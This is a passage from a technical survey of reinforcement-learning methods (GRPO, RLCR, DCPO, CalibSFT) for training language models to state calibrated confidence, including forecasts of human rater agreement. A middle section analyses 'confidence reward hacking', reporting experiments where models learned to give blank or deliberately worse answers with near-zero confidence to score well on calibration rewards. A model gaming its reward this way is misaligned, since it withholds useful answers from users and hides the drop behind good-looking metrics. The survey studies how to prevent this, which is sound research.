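The reward based on the majority label improved accuracy but moved the probabilities further from the human votes than they were before training. The reward based on the averaged label improved accuracy and moved the probabilities closer to the votes. This is good evidence that GRPO can learn from averaged human votes with the division in place, as the derivation suggests for large panels. Wu and colleagues didn't try a reward based on one randomly drawn rater, so their results don't show how much the averaging contributed.

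The weight in the last row probably did less than they suggest. It multiplies the reward of every response to an item by the same number, which is larger when raters disagree more. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the item's rewards, which almost exactly cancels that number, except on unanimous items, where the weight is zero and the item drops out of training. ChaosNLI has a hundred raters per item, and they are rarely unanimous, so the improvement there may be due to chance. On one of the two emotion datasets, the weighted version was further from the human votes, at 0.465 compared with 0.449 without the weight.

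Their choice of distance also matters for small panels because the Jensen–Shannon distance, unlike squared error, can favour overconfidence when $\hat p$ comes from a few people. Suppose 90% of raters would choose one of two options, and five people rate each item. Stating a confidence of 1 gives an average distance from the panel's votes of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while stating the true 0.9 gives 0.20. The emotion datasets had only 5 to 12 labels per item.

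### When there are only three raters

Many datasets have only three raters per item. The Brier reward without the division still works with three, because the expected reward is highest at $c=p$. Using three raters instead of one also reduces the standard deviation of the rater noise by 42%. Averaging the three ratings removes the noise from picking one of them at random, but $\hat p$ still has sampling error because it comes from only those three people.

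If the developer keeps the division, three raters give only partial protection. When the responses in a group are close together, the division makes the Brier reward act almost like absolute error, as the previous section showed. The model then learns the median of $\hat p$, not its mean. If 85% of raters prefer B, a panel of three is unanimous for B 61% of the time, so the median is 1 and training pushes the model towards certainty.

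With three raters, this happens whenever more than about 79% of people agree. The threshold rises to 93% with ten raters and 99.3% with a hundred. Between 50% and 79% agreement, the model moves towards 2/3 with three raters. These figures are also derived, and they assume tightly bunched responses. A developer with three raters per item should therefore probably average the votes and also remove the division, especially on a moderation platform that acts at 0.9.

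### More raters or more items?

Singh and colleagues argue that when raters systematically disagree, their vote shares estimate the true split far better than any single vote does. That is true for one item, but a fixed budget also limits how many items the developer can label. Suppose the developer buys $B$ votes and puts $m$ on each item. Let $V_{\text{item}}$ be the variance of the training update between items, and $V_{\text{rater}}$ the variance from drawing different raters on the same item. Without the division, the variance of the average update is

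$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{rater}}/m}{B/m}=\frac{m\,V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{rater}}}{B}.$$

This is lowest at $m=1$. A vote reduces rater noise equally whether it is on a new item or one already rated, but only a vote on a new item also reduces the noise from having a limited set of items. In practice, new items also add new topics and kinds of disagreement. The result fits *Judging with Confidence*, where GRPO did better with single model-generated votes on more prompts.

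The calculation assumes that new items cost nothing beyond the votes. If each item costs $a$ to collect and to generate responses for, and each vote costs $b$, the best number of raters is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{rater}}}{V_{\text{item}}}}.$$

If an item costs as much as a vote and the rater variance is nine times the item variance, three raters per item is best. If the votes already exist, as in the Reddit data, the cost per vote $b$ is zero and the developer should use them all.

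Later votes on the same item also tend to add less. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured this on three conversation datasets with emotion labels from three people. They predicted one person's label from none, one or both of the other two labels. On one dataset, the first vote improved the log score by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. On all three, the second vote added 32% to 38% as much as the first. Their forecasts didn't use the conversation, so a model that reads it might gain less from both votes.

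Training for many passes over the same items is a reason to collect more votes on each one. *Same Target, Different Basins* trained an image classifier for 200 passes, with a label for each image drawn from human votes. Drawing a new label on every pass gave a log loss of 0.503, while keeping each label for 50 passes gave 0.669. A language model could likewise memorise a single person's vote if it sees that vote repeatedly. The experiment used ordinary supervised training, and it is unknown how quickly the same problem would appear with GRPO.

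Averaging judges can also fail to help when the aim is to score quality. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a medical chatbot on scores from two language models. The chatbot scored 0.307 when trained on the average of the two judges and 0.338 when trained on the better judge alone. The score rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most. When the aim is to predict agreement rates, no single rater is the better judge in this sense, and leaving out the disagreements would remove what the model is meant to learn.

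Test sets need separate planning because the best number of raters depends on what the developer measures. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that extra raters were more useful than extra items for comparing two models on absolute error. Even with 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 raters per item to reach statistical significance.

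Raters' habits can further increase the number of raters needed per test item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 after accounting for how the same people rated different items. A developer who can afford 50,000 votes and needs to compare two similar models might therefore buy one vote on each of 25,000 training items and 25 votes on each of 1,000 test items.

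## Can a model gain by giving a worse answer with low confidence?

A model can gain this way if the reward scores only the stated confidence or gives it too much weight. So far the model has mostly been forecasting a fixed event, whether a rater prefers B. A developer may instead want the model to choose an answer and state the chance that a rater will accept it. The model can then get a higher reward by writing an answer that everyone rejects, because that answer's acceptance rate is easy to forecast. A large enough reward for acceptance removes this incentive.

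### Why a hopeless answer can pay

Suppose the user asks how to keep basil fresh and the model writes its own advice. The label $y$ is 1 if a rater accepts the advice and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of raters who would accept it. The expected Brier reward has the same form as before:

$$-(c-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

When the event is fixed in advance, the second term is the same for every response. The model can improve only the first term, so stating 0 on the original basil item, where 70% prefer B, scores −0.70. When the model writes the answer, $p$ depends on that answer, so the model can shrink the second term by choosing an answer that raters agree about. If 40% of raters would accept the best advice the model can give, giving it with an honest confidence of 0.4 scores −0.24. A blank reply with a confidence of 0 scores 0, the maximum. Advice that everyone accepts, stated with a confidence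 of 1, would also score 0, but the model may not be able to write any.

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues produced it by continuing to train one of their models with the Brier reward alone. The model's accuracy on their test questions fell from 63% to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and ECE were both perfect.

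### Adding a reward for acceptance

Damani and colleagues' remedy is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which rewards the answer and the confidence together:

$$r=y-(c-y)^2.$$

In their work $y$ records whether the answer is correct. If it records a rater's acceptance instead, the expected reward is

$$p-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

Both parts of their theorem follow from this formula. For any given answer, stating a confidence of $p$ maximizes the reward. The reward is then $p^2$, so when each answer's stated confidence equals its $p$, the answer with the highest $p$ gets the highest reward.

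Whether a model can gain this way depends on the weight $w$ given to the squared error. An answer whose stated confidence equals its probability of acceptance, $p$, has an expected reward of $p-wp(1-p)$. The table compares three replies to the basil question. The last column adds the log reward, instead of the Brier reward, to the reward for acceptance.

| Reply, with honest confidence | Brier alone | Joint, $w=1$ | Joint, $w=2$ | Joint, log |
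|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best advice, accepted by 40% | −0.24 | **0.16** | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| Weaker advice, accepted by 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Blank reply, accepted by nobody | **0** | 0 | **0** | **0** |

The best advice gets the highest reward with a weight of 1, but the blank reply does with a weight of 2. In a GRPO group with three copies of the best advice and one blank reply, raising the weight from 1 to 2 changes the blank reply's expected advantage from −0.12 to +0.06, so training would reinforce the blank reply instead of discouraging it.

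The log reward fails because its penalties have no limit. Suppose the developer multiplies the reward for acceptance by $\lambda$. Raising an answer's acceptance rate slightly then changes the expected reward at a rate of

$$\lambda+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This rate is negative when $p$ is close enough to 0, however large $\lambda$ is. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the range of $p$ in which a worse answer gets a higher reward but never eliminates it. For the Brier reward, the corresponding rate is $\lambda-1+2p$, which is never negative if $\lambda$ is at least 1.

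### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs from each training question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO on 20,000 questions, sampling 32 responses to each. The table also gives averages over six kinds of question the model had not trained on.

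| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only for correctness stated near-certainty on almost every question and was wrong 37% of the time, which is why its ECE was 0.37. The RLCR model's stated confidences spread over the whole range.

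RLCR's results are closer to those of the classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first one is right, which reduced ECE to 0.07. RLCR's practical advantage on familiar questions is therefore mostly that it needs only one model. On mathematics, both methods reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

The gain also varied between models. RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

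Ordinary reinforcement learning worsened Qwen2.5-7B's calibration only on unfamiliar tasks, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, training for correctness lowered the model's ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because it was right more often. Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36. These results only partly support the claim by Isha Puri, one of the lead researchers, in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration.

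Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward, though having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence also helped. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the log reward fails in the way their theory predicts. They built an artificial task with five options, each with a hidden probability. The model saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next one, and the prompt allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. With the log version of the joint reward, the model soon answered −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

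This task resembles human agreement more closely than the others because the next draw is random, like the next rater's opinion. But the prompt told the model about this way of gaming the reward. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't mention it, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming.

### Two conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan and colleagues (July 2026) worked out which joint rewards are safe in general. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for an incorrect one. They prove that honest confidence in the best available answer is always optimal if two conditions hold:

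- the reward is proper, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of being correct;
- at confidences close to 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as an incorrect one, or $f(0)\ge g(0)$.

The second condition is enough because, under a proper reward, $f(c)$ never falls and $g(c)$ never rises as $c$ rises. If $f(0) \ge g(0)$, then $f(c) \ge g(c)$ for every $c$. The difference $f(p)-g(p)$ is also the rate at which the expected reward changes as an answer improves, provided the model reports its confidence honestly. Since this rate is never negative, a better answer never earns a lower expected reward.

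With a Brier weight of 1, $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0, so the reward barely passes. With a weight of 2, $f(0)$ is −1 and the reward fails. The log version also fails, because its $f(0)$ is minus infinity.

Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from fixed bonuses, every safe reward is a weighted sum of scores from quizzes of a kind described by Kalai and colleagues. Each quiz gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for skipping the question, and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The value of $t$ varies between quizzes, and stating a confidence of $c$ means answering in every quiz with $t$ below $c$. An honest model therefore never answers in a quiz where its expected score is negative, and a better answer can only raise its expected total. RLCR weights each quiz by $2(1-t)$, so quizzes with smaller penalties count more.

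A reward that fails the second condition has two thresholds. With a Brier weight of 2, slightly improving an answer lowers the expected reward if $p$ is below 0.25, and a hopeless answer has a higher expected reward than the best one if the best answer's $p$ is below 0.5. For the log version, these thresholds are about 0.27 and 0.65. The model therefore gains by giving hopeless answers to hard questions and its best answers to easy ones. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can rise during training and hide this.

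### What happened in training

To test this, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets with Dr. GRPO, sampling eight responses to each question. One dataset was their own version of the modified HotpotQA. Easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so the model has to answer the hard ones from memory. The table gives the model's accuracy.

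| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Joint, Brier weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Joint, Brier weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Joint, log weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Joint, log weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

A Brier weight of 1 had almost no effect on accuracy. A weight of 2 cut it by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, and the log version reduced accuracy even more. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

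The last row shows that a small enough log weight is safe in practice. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converted to a value of $p$ no lower than 1/202. With a log weight of 0.19, a worse answer earns more only when $p$ is below 1/203, so the model could not state a confidence low enough to gain from one.

The predicted gaming didn't always appear. On the mathematics dataset BigMath, the model answered 32.3% of hard questions correctly with the correctness reward and 31.9% with a Brier weight of 2, even though a hopeless answer should often have earned more. On DeepMath, a harder mathematics dataset, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty with the same Brier weight. The larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse on DeepMath, answering 69% of questions correctly with a Brier weight of 2 and 79% with the log version.

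One reason may be that GRPO can reinforce only responses the model already samples. Before training, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions, as judged by another model, but about 3% of the DeepMath questions. After training on the HotpotQA questions with a Brier weight of 2, it declined to answer 53% of the hard ones. This can't explain why Qwen2.5 gamed the reward on DeepMath but not on BigMath. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when gaming occurs.

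Their results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, show that a developer could easily miss it. The table compares the untrained model with versions trained on the modified HotpotQA.

| | Overall accuracy | Easy | Hard | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 0.41 |
| Brier weight 1 | 41.9% | 64.5% | 21.0% | 0.21 |
| Brier weight 2 | 29.8% | 60.8% | 6.7% | 0.12 |

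With a weight of 2, the model improved on easy questions and got worse on hard ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Its Brier score was much better than that of the model trained with a weight of 1, because a wrong answer with a confidence near 0 scores almost perfectly. A developer who chose between the two by Brier score would pick the model that had learned to give worse answers to hard questions with low confidence. The developer can detect this by comparing the model's accuracy on hard questions with that of a model trained only for correctness.

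In theory, the log version should be easier to game than a Brier weight of 2, but Gemma's accuracy with it was 42.0%, slightly higher than with the safe Brier weight.

A reward that meets both conditions can still favor an attempt only slightly over a blank answer. With a Brier weight of 1, an answer that is correct 5% of the time scores an average of only 0.0025 more than a blank one, compared with 0.05 more under the correctness reward. This may be why Qwen3-4B, after training with a Brier weight of 1, still declined 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions, about as many as before. Training with the correctness reward reduced that to 6%.

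### Rewards that lean one way

Among rewards that can't be gamed, a developer can choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues order several by how heavily they penalise overconfidence. The correctness reward doesn't penalise it at all. RLCR's reward is in the middle and treats overconfidence and underconfidence equally. A hybrid of Brier and log, $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$, penalises overconfidence most heavily. Two adjustable families, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, fall between these three.

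The second and third columns below show how much expected reward the model loses by stating 0.9 or 0.5 when the true rate is 0.7. The last two columns show results from training Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath. The excess is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Excess confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 | 0.317 |
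| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 | 0.183 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 | 0.056 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 | 0.024 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 | 0.044 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 | 0.047 |

All the rewards but the first are strictly proper, so 0.7 is still the best number to state. Their lean matters only when the model can't match the true rate exactly. Rewards further down the table generally produced less overconfidence, and the other datasets showed a similar, though not perfectly regular, trend. But RLCR's reward left Gemma 6 points underconfident, while a reward meant to lean further toward underconfidence left it 9 points overconfident.

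The asymmetry of the penalties is probably only part of the explanation. The rewards near the top also have smaller penalties in both directions, and the model was about 70 points overconfident before reinforcement learning began. Overconfidence-1000 may have corrected this too slowly for 500 steps to be enough.

A moderation platform that removes comments at 0.9 and above might prefer a reward that leans towards underconfidence, though such a reward can lower accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy questions was 53% with the correctness reward, 51% with RLCR's and 33% with the hybrid. The hybrid passes both conditions, so the model couldn't get more reward by answering wrongly. But the hybrid gives less reward than RLCR's for answers that are unlikely to be right (about 0.09 versus 0.16 at $p=0.4$), which may have slowed learning on a dataset this hard.

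### When raters replace the answer key

The proof of Damani and colleagues' theorem assumes only that each answer has some probability of success, so it also applies when success means acceptance by a randomly drawn rater. Tan and colleagues assume a fixed set of correct answers, but their algebra also uses only the probability of success. However, all the experiments except the five-option task used questions with fixed answers, so applying the results to human agreement is an inference.

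The first term now rewards the most popular answer instead of the correct one. Suppose again that a kitchen trial favours answer A while 70% of people prefer B. Under the joint reward, B with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49, and A with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. Training therefore favours B, and the stated 0.7 accurately predicts the share of people who prefer it. But a user who reads 0.7 as the chance that the advice works would be misled.

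The most popular answer may be worse in other ways. If 60% of raters would accept a specific tip and 80% would accept "keep it somewhere cool and check it often", the vague reply earns 0.64 and the useful one 0.36. Confident wording also raises the first term if it persuades raters. Neither of Tan and colleagues' conditions rules this out, because both concern whether the model gives the answer most likely to succeed, however success is defined.

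The joint reward also favours the majority's answer every time, even on a 51–49 split, so the minority's answer disappears from the model's replies. The stated confidence of 0.51 at least shows that a minority disagrees, and a reward for acceptance alone would not encourage the model to report that.

Greater capability also offers less protection against gaming on divisive questions than on mathematics. A better model can raise its chance of solving a mathematics problem high enough that giving up would earn less reward, but even the best possible answer to a divisive question may never win more than 40% of raters. A Brier weight of 2 that seems harmless with a strong model on mathematics could therefore still reward blank replies to questions about taste or politics.

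Limiting the model to a choice between A and B helps because at least half the raters always agree with the more popular verdict. With a Brier weight of up to 2, refusing to choose therefore never has a higher expected reward than giving that verdict. With the log version, refusing still has a higher expected reward on a 60–40 split.

Several raters per response help as well, if the developer scores the confidence against their average. With $m$ raters, the reward $\hat p-w(c-\hat p)^2$ has an expected value, when the confidence is honest, of

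$$p-\frac{w}{m}\,p(1-p).$$

With three raters, any Brier weight up to 3 would therefore be safe. At a weight of 2, the advice that 40% accept would earn 0.24 instead of −0.08. This works only if the penalty is the squared distance between the stated confidence and the raters' average verdict. Averaging the raters' separate Brier rewards would restore the original incentive, because the two methods differ by an amount that varies from answer to answer. For a fixed event, that amount would be the same for every answer and would cancel within the group. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

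The main practical obstacle is getting labels. Votes collected in advance can score either verdict when the model chooses between A and B, but if it writes its own answers, people have to judge new text throughout training. Each of Tan and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-3B produced 256,000 responses (64 questions per step, eight responses per question, 500 steps). A developer would probably use a reward model or an autorater to judge that many. The stated confidence would then predict whether that judge accepts the answer, and would reflect any bias the judge has toward confident wording.

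## How can training correct the confidence without harming the answer?

Training is less likely to harm the answer if the stated confidence gets its own learning signal. RLCR, the joint reward from the previous section, scores the answer and the confidence together, and GRPO applies that score to the whole response. Other methods reward the two parts separately, train the confidence by ordinary gradient descent, or use a small second model to produce the confidence. Researchers have tested them only on tasks with an accepted right answer, so it is an inference that they would also work for human agreement.

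### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose the model writes four responses with advice on keeping basil fresh, one rater judges each, and the reward is RLCR's $y-(c-y)^2$. The advantages below are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Advice | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.86 |
| Accepted | 0.2 | 0.36 | +0.23 |
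| Rejected | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Rejected | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.94 |

Training makes the misplaced 0.2 more likely because it came after good advice, and the sensible 0.1 less likely because it came after bad advice. Training can also harm the answer. If raters accepted all four responses, and three stated 0.9 while one stated 0.2, the response with 0.2 would get an advantage of −0.47. Training would then make its good advice less likely because the stated confidence was too low.

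These errors average out for the confidence number. The model writes it after the answer, so it can't affect whether the rater accepts the advice. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that the acceptance term therefore adds noise to the number's gradient without changing its expected value. The effect on the answer doesn't average out. Its tokens get credit for being easy to forecast, which makes confidence reward hacking possible.

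### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving calibration works against accuracy when a model is overconfident. Let $\phi$ be the confidence of one response, $C$ the average confidence over the model's responses to a prompt, and $A$ the share that are correct. One way to lower $C$ is to make confident responses less likely. If confident responses are more often correct, this also lowers accuracy. In their proof, the inner product of the gradients for accuracy and calibration is

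$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\phi),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between $C$ and $A$. The inner product is negative when $C>A$ and the covariance is positive, so a step that improves calibration lowers accuracy.

However, this calculation holds $A$ fixed, although $A$ also changes when the responses do. If $\ell$ is the squared gap, including that change gives

$$2(C-A)\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y)-\mathrm{Cov}(y,\phi)\bigr].$$

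This is never negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance can't exceed the variance when $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. Being right more often also narrows the gap.

RLCR also scores each response individually rather than scoring their average. At a confidence of 0.9, its calibration term penalises a wrong answer by 0.81 and a right one by 0.01, so it favours right answers. It favours wrong answers only when confidence is below 0.5. The proof is therefore a weak explanation for RLCR's drops in accuracy.

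Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, prove a related result, that GRPO's advantage estimates work against calibration because they ignore the model's uncertainty. They define calibration as assigning higher probability to correct responses than to incorrect ones, which differs from stating an accurate confidence number.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

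Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), doesn't depend on that proof. A marker splits each response into the reasoning and answer on one side and the stated confidence on the other. Each part has its own reward:

$$r_i^{\text{answer}}=y_i,\qquad r_i^{\text{confidence}}=-\bigl|c_i-t_i\bigr|,\qquad t_i=\lambda\bar y+(1-\lambda)y_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct, and $\bar y$ is the share of correct answers in the group. GRPO normalises the two rewards separately. It applies the answer's advantage only to tokens before the marker and the confidence's advantage only to tokens after it.

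The smoothed target $t_i$ is less noisy than a single outcome. If five of eight responses are correct and $\lambda=0.5$, the target is about 0.81 for the correct responses and 0.31 for the incorrect ones, instead of 1 and 0.

DCPO gives the answer's tokens no credit for an easy forecast, which removes the direct incentive for confidence reward hacking. The answer and the stated confidence still share the same weights, so training the confidence can affect the answers indirectly.

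The absolute error remains a problem. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for 70% of responses and 0.35 for the rest. The average absolute error is lowest when the model states the median, 0.85, while the average squared error would be lowest at the mean, 0.70.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with $G=8$. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over five benchmarks. Removing the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. Using only the group's accuracy as the target raised ECE to 0.209, because correct and incorrect answers to a question then had the same target. Using only the single outcome lowered accuracy to 58.7% and raised ECE slightly to 0.138.

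Three later studies trained DCPO and RLCR on the same model and collection of problems: the confidence-priors study cited above, the one by Fan and colleagues, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy on mathematics, followed by the ECE of the stated confidence. The test sets differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
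|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Ni and colleagues | 60.2%, 0.339 | 53.9%, 0.105 | 58.8%, 0.139 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |

DCPO was 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than RLCR in three of the four studies. DCPO's ECE was lower than RLCR's in two studies and higher in the other two, and in Fan and colleagues' runs it was also higher than with no calibration reward. Separate rewards seem to preserve accuracy fairly well, but they don't reliably improve calibration.

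Just asking a model to state its confidence can also lower its accuracy. The models trained only for correctness scored 60.4% in Ma and colleagues' study and 63.8% in Ni and colleagues' when they didn't have to state a confidence, about three points higher than in the table. Ni and colleagues report that DCPO lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, but they measured that drop from the 63.8%, so much of it may come from asking for a confidence.

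For human agreement, a rater's label would replace correctness in the answer's reward. The group average $\bar y$ would also need to be replaced as the confidence target, because it averages over the model's answers rather than over people. If all eight responses to the basil item pick B and the rater preferred B, $\bar y$ is 1, even though three raters in ten disagree. A better target is the averaged label, which is $\hat p$ for a response that picks B and $1-\hat p$ for one that picks A, scored by squared error.

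### GRPO can reinforce only the numbers it samples

Separate rewards don't help if the model almost never states the right confidence. The confidence-priors study, from September 2026, sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

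The study treats the number as a choice among fixed values. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the model writes value $k$, $u_k$ the expected Brier reward for that value, and $J$ the average expected reward over all the values. The gradient for the raw score that controls value $k$ is

$$\pi_k\,(u_k-J).$$

Suppose on the basil item, the model writes 0.95 on 98% of tries and 0.7 on the other 2%. Writing 0.7 earns 0.0625 more reward on average, but its gradient is only about 0.0012. If the two numbers were equally likely, the gradient would be about 13 times larger. With $G=8$, 85% of groups would contain only 0.95, so every advantage in them would be zero. With $G=32$, 52% of groups still would.

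The gradient grows as 0.7 becomes more common, so a skewed start delays learning but doesn't prevent it. In the study's training runs with RLCR, DCPO and a third method, ECE fell, but the models became worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Eight responses to the same question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

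On the test sets, a correct answer from the untrained model had a 72% chance of getting a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. After training, this rose to between 78% and 82% for four of the five methods the study tested. The models therefore learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones, despite the skewed start.

The study's remedy is CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

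1. The untrained model writes 50 responses to each problem.
2. A program replaces the number in each response with the average of the problem's success rate and that response's own outcome, 0 or 1.
3. The developer picks equally many examples for each of 100 confidence values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model trains on the number in every example, but on the reasoning and answer only where the answer is correct.

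The study proves that the mixed target in step 2 leaves the best number unchanged under any strictly proper scoring rule. Balancing the examples in step 3 breaks this guarantee, so the researchers checked its effect on calibration by experiment.

The table gives ECE with and without CalibSFT, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight of other kinds.

| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with | Other tasks, without | Other tasks, with |
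|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.469 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |

CalibSFT lowered ECE for all five methods, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on the other tasks. On mathematics, CalibSFT alone was about as well calibrated as RLCR alone but 7 points less accurate. The main drawback is the amount of sampling needed to generate the data. The researchers sampled about 1.85 million responses to get 34,900 training examples, while the reinforcement learning updates used about 82,000 responses.

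To match human agreement, a developer would replace the mixed target with the averaged label $\hat p$. Because this target comes from people rather than the model's success rate, each item would need only a few sampled responses, but it would also need several raters. With one rater per item, every target is 0 or 1, so supervised training on items like the basil one would teach the model to write 1 on 70% of tries and 0 on the rest. The study measured the untrained models' skewed distribution only on mathematics problems, and forecasts of human votes may be less skewed before training.

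### The same limit in decision tasks

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (January 2026) found a similar limit for token probabilities in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. Their models reasoned about a question and then wrote a one-token decision, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers used that token's probability as the confidence, so their results don't directly concern stated confidence.

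Researchers sampled 64 responses per question from three untrained Qwen3 models, on common-sense questions and content moderation. Depending on the model and task, the model gave the decision token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses. GRPO therefore had almost no responses with moderate confidence to reinforce.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that had led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

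One fix removes GRPO's advantage from the decision token and trains that token with a supervised loss. The target is certainty when the decision is right and an even split between the options when it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on content moderation, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.107 to 0.071, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.5%. Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning had a lower ECE, at 0.039, but its accuracy was also slightly lower, at 88.1%.

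The even split keeps the token's probability from falling so low that the decision contradicts the reasoning, but leaves some overconfidence. With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the average target is $0.7\times1+0.3\times0.5=0.85$. For human agreement, a developer could use $\hat p$ as the target for B and $1-\hat p$ for A, which would make 0.7 the best value on the basil item. The token might then sometimes contradict the reasoning.

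### A confidence output with its own gradient

Fan and colleagues avoid sampling the number. Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, a program reads the raw scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ of these tokens and calculates

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}.$$

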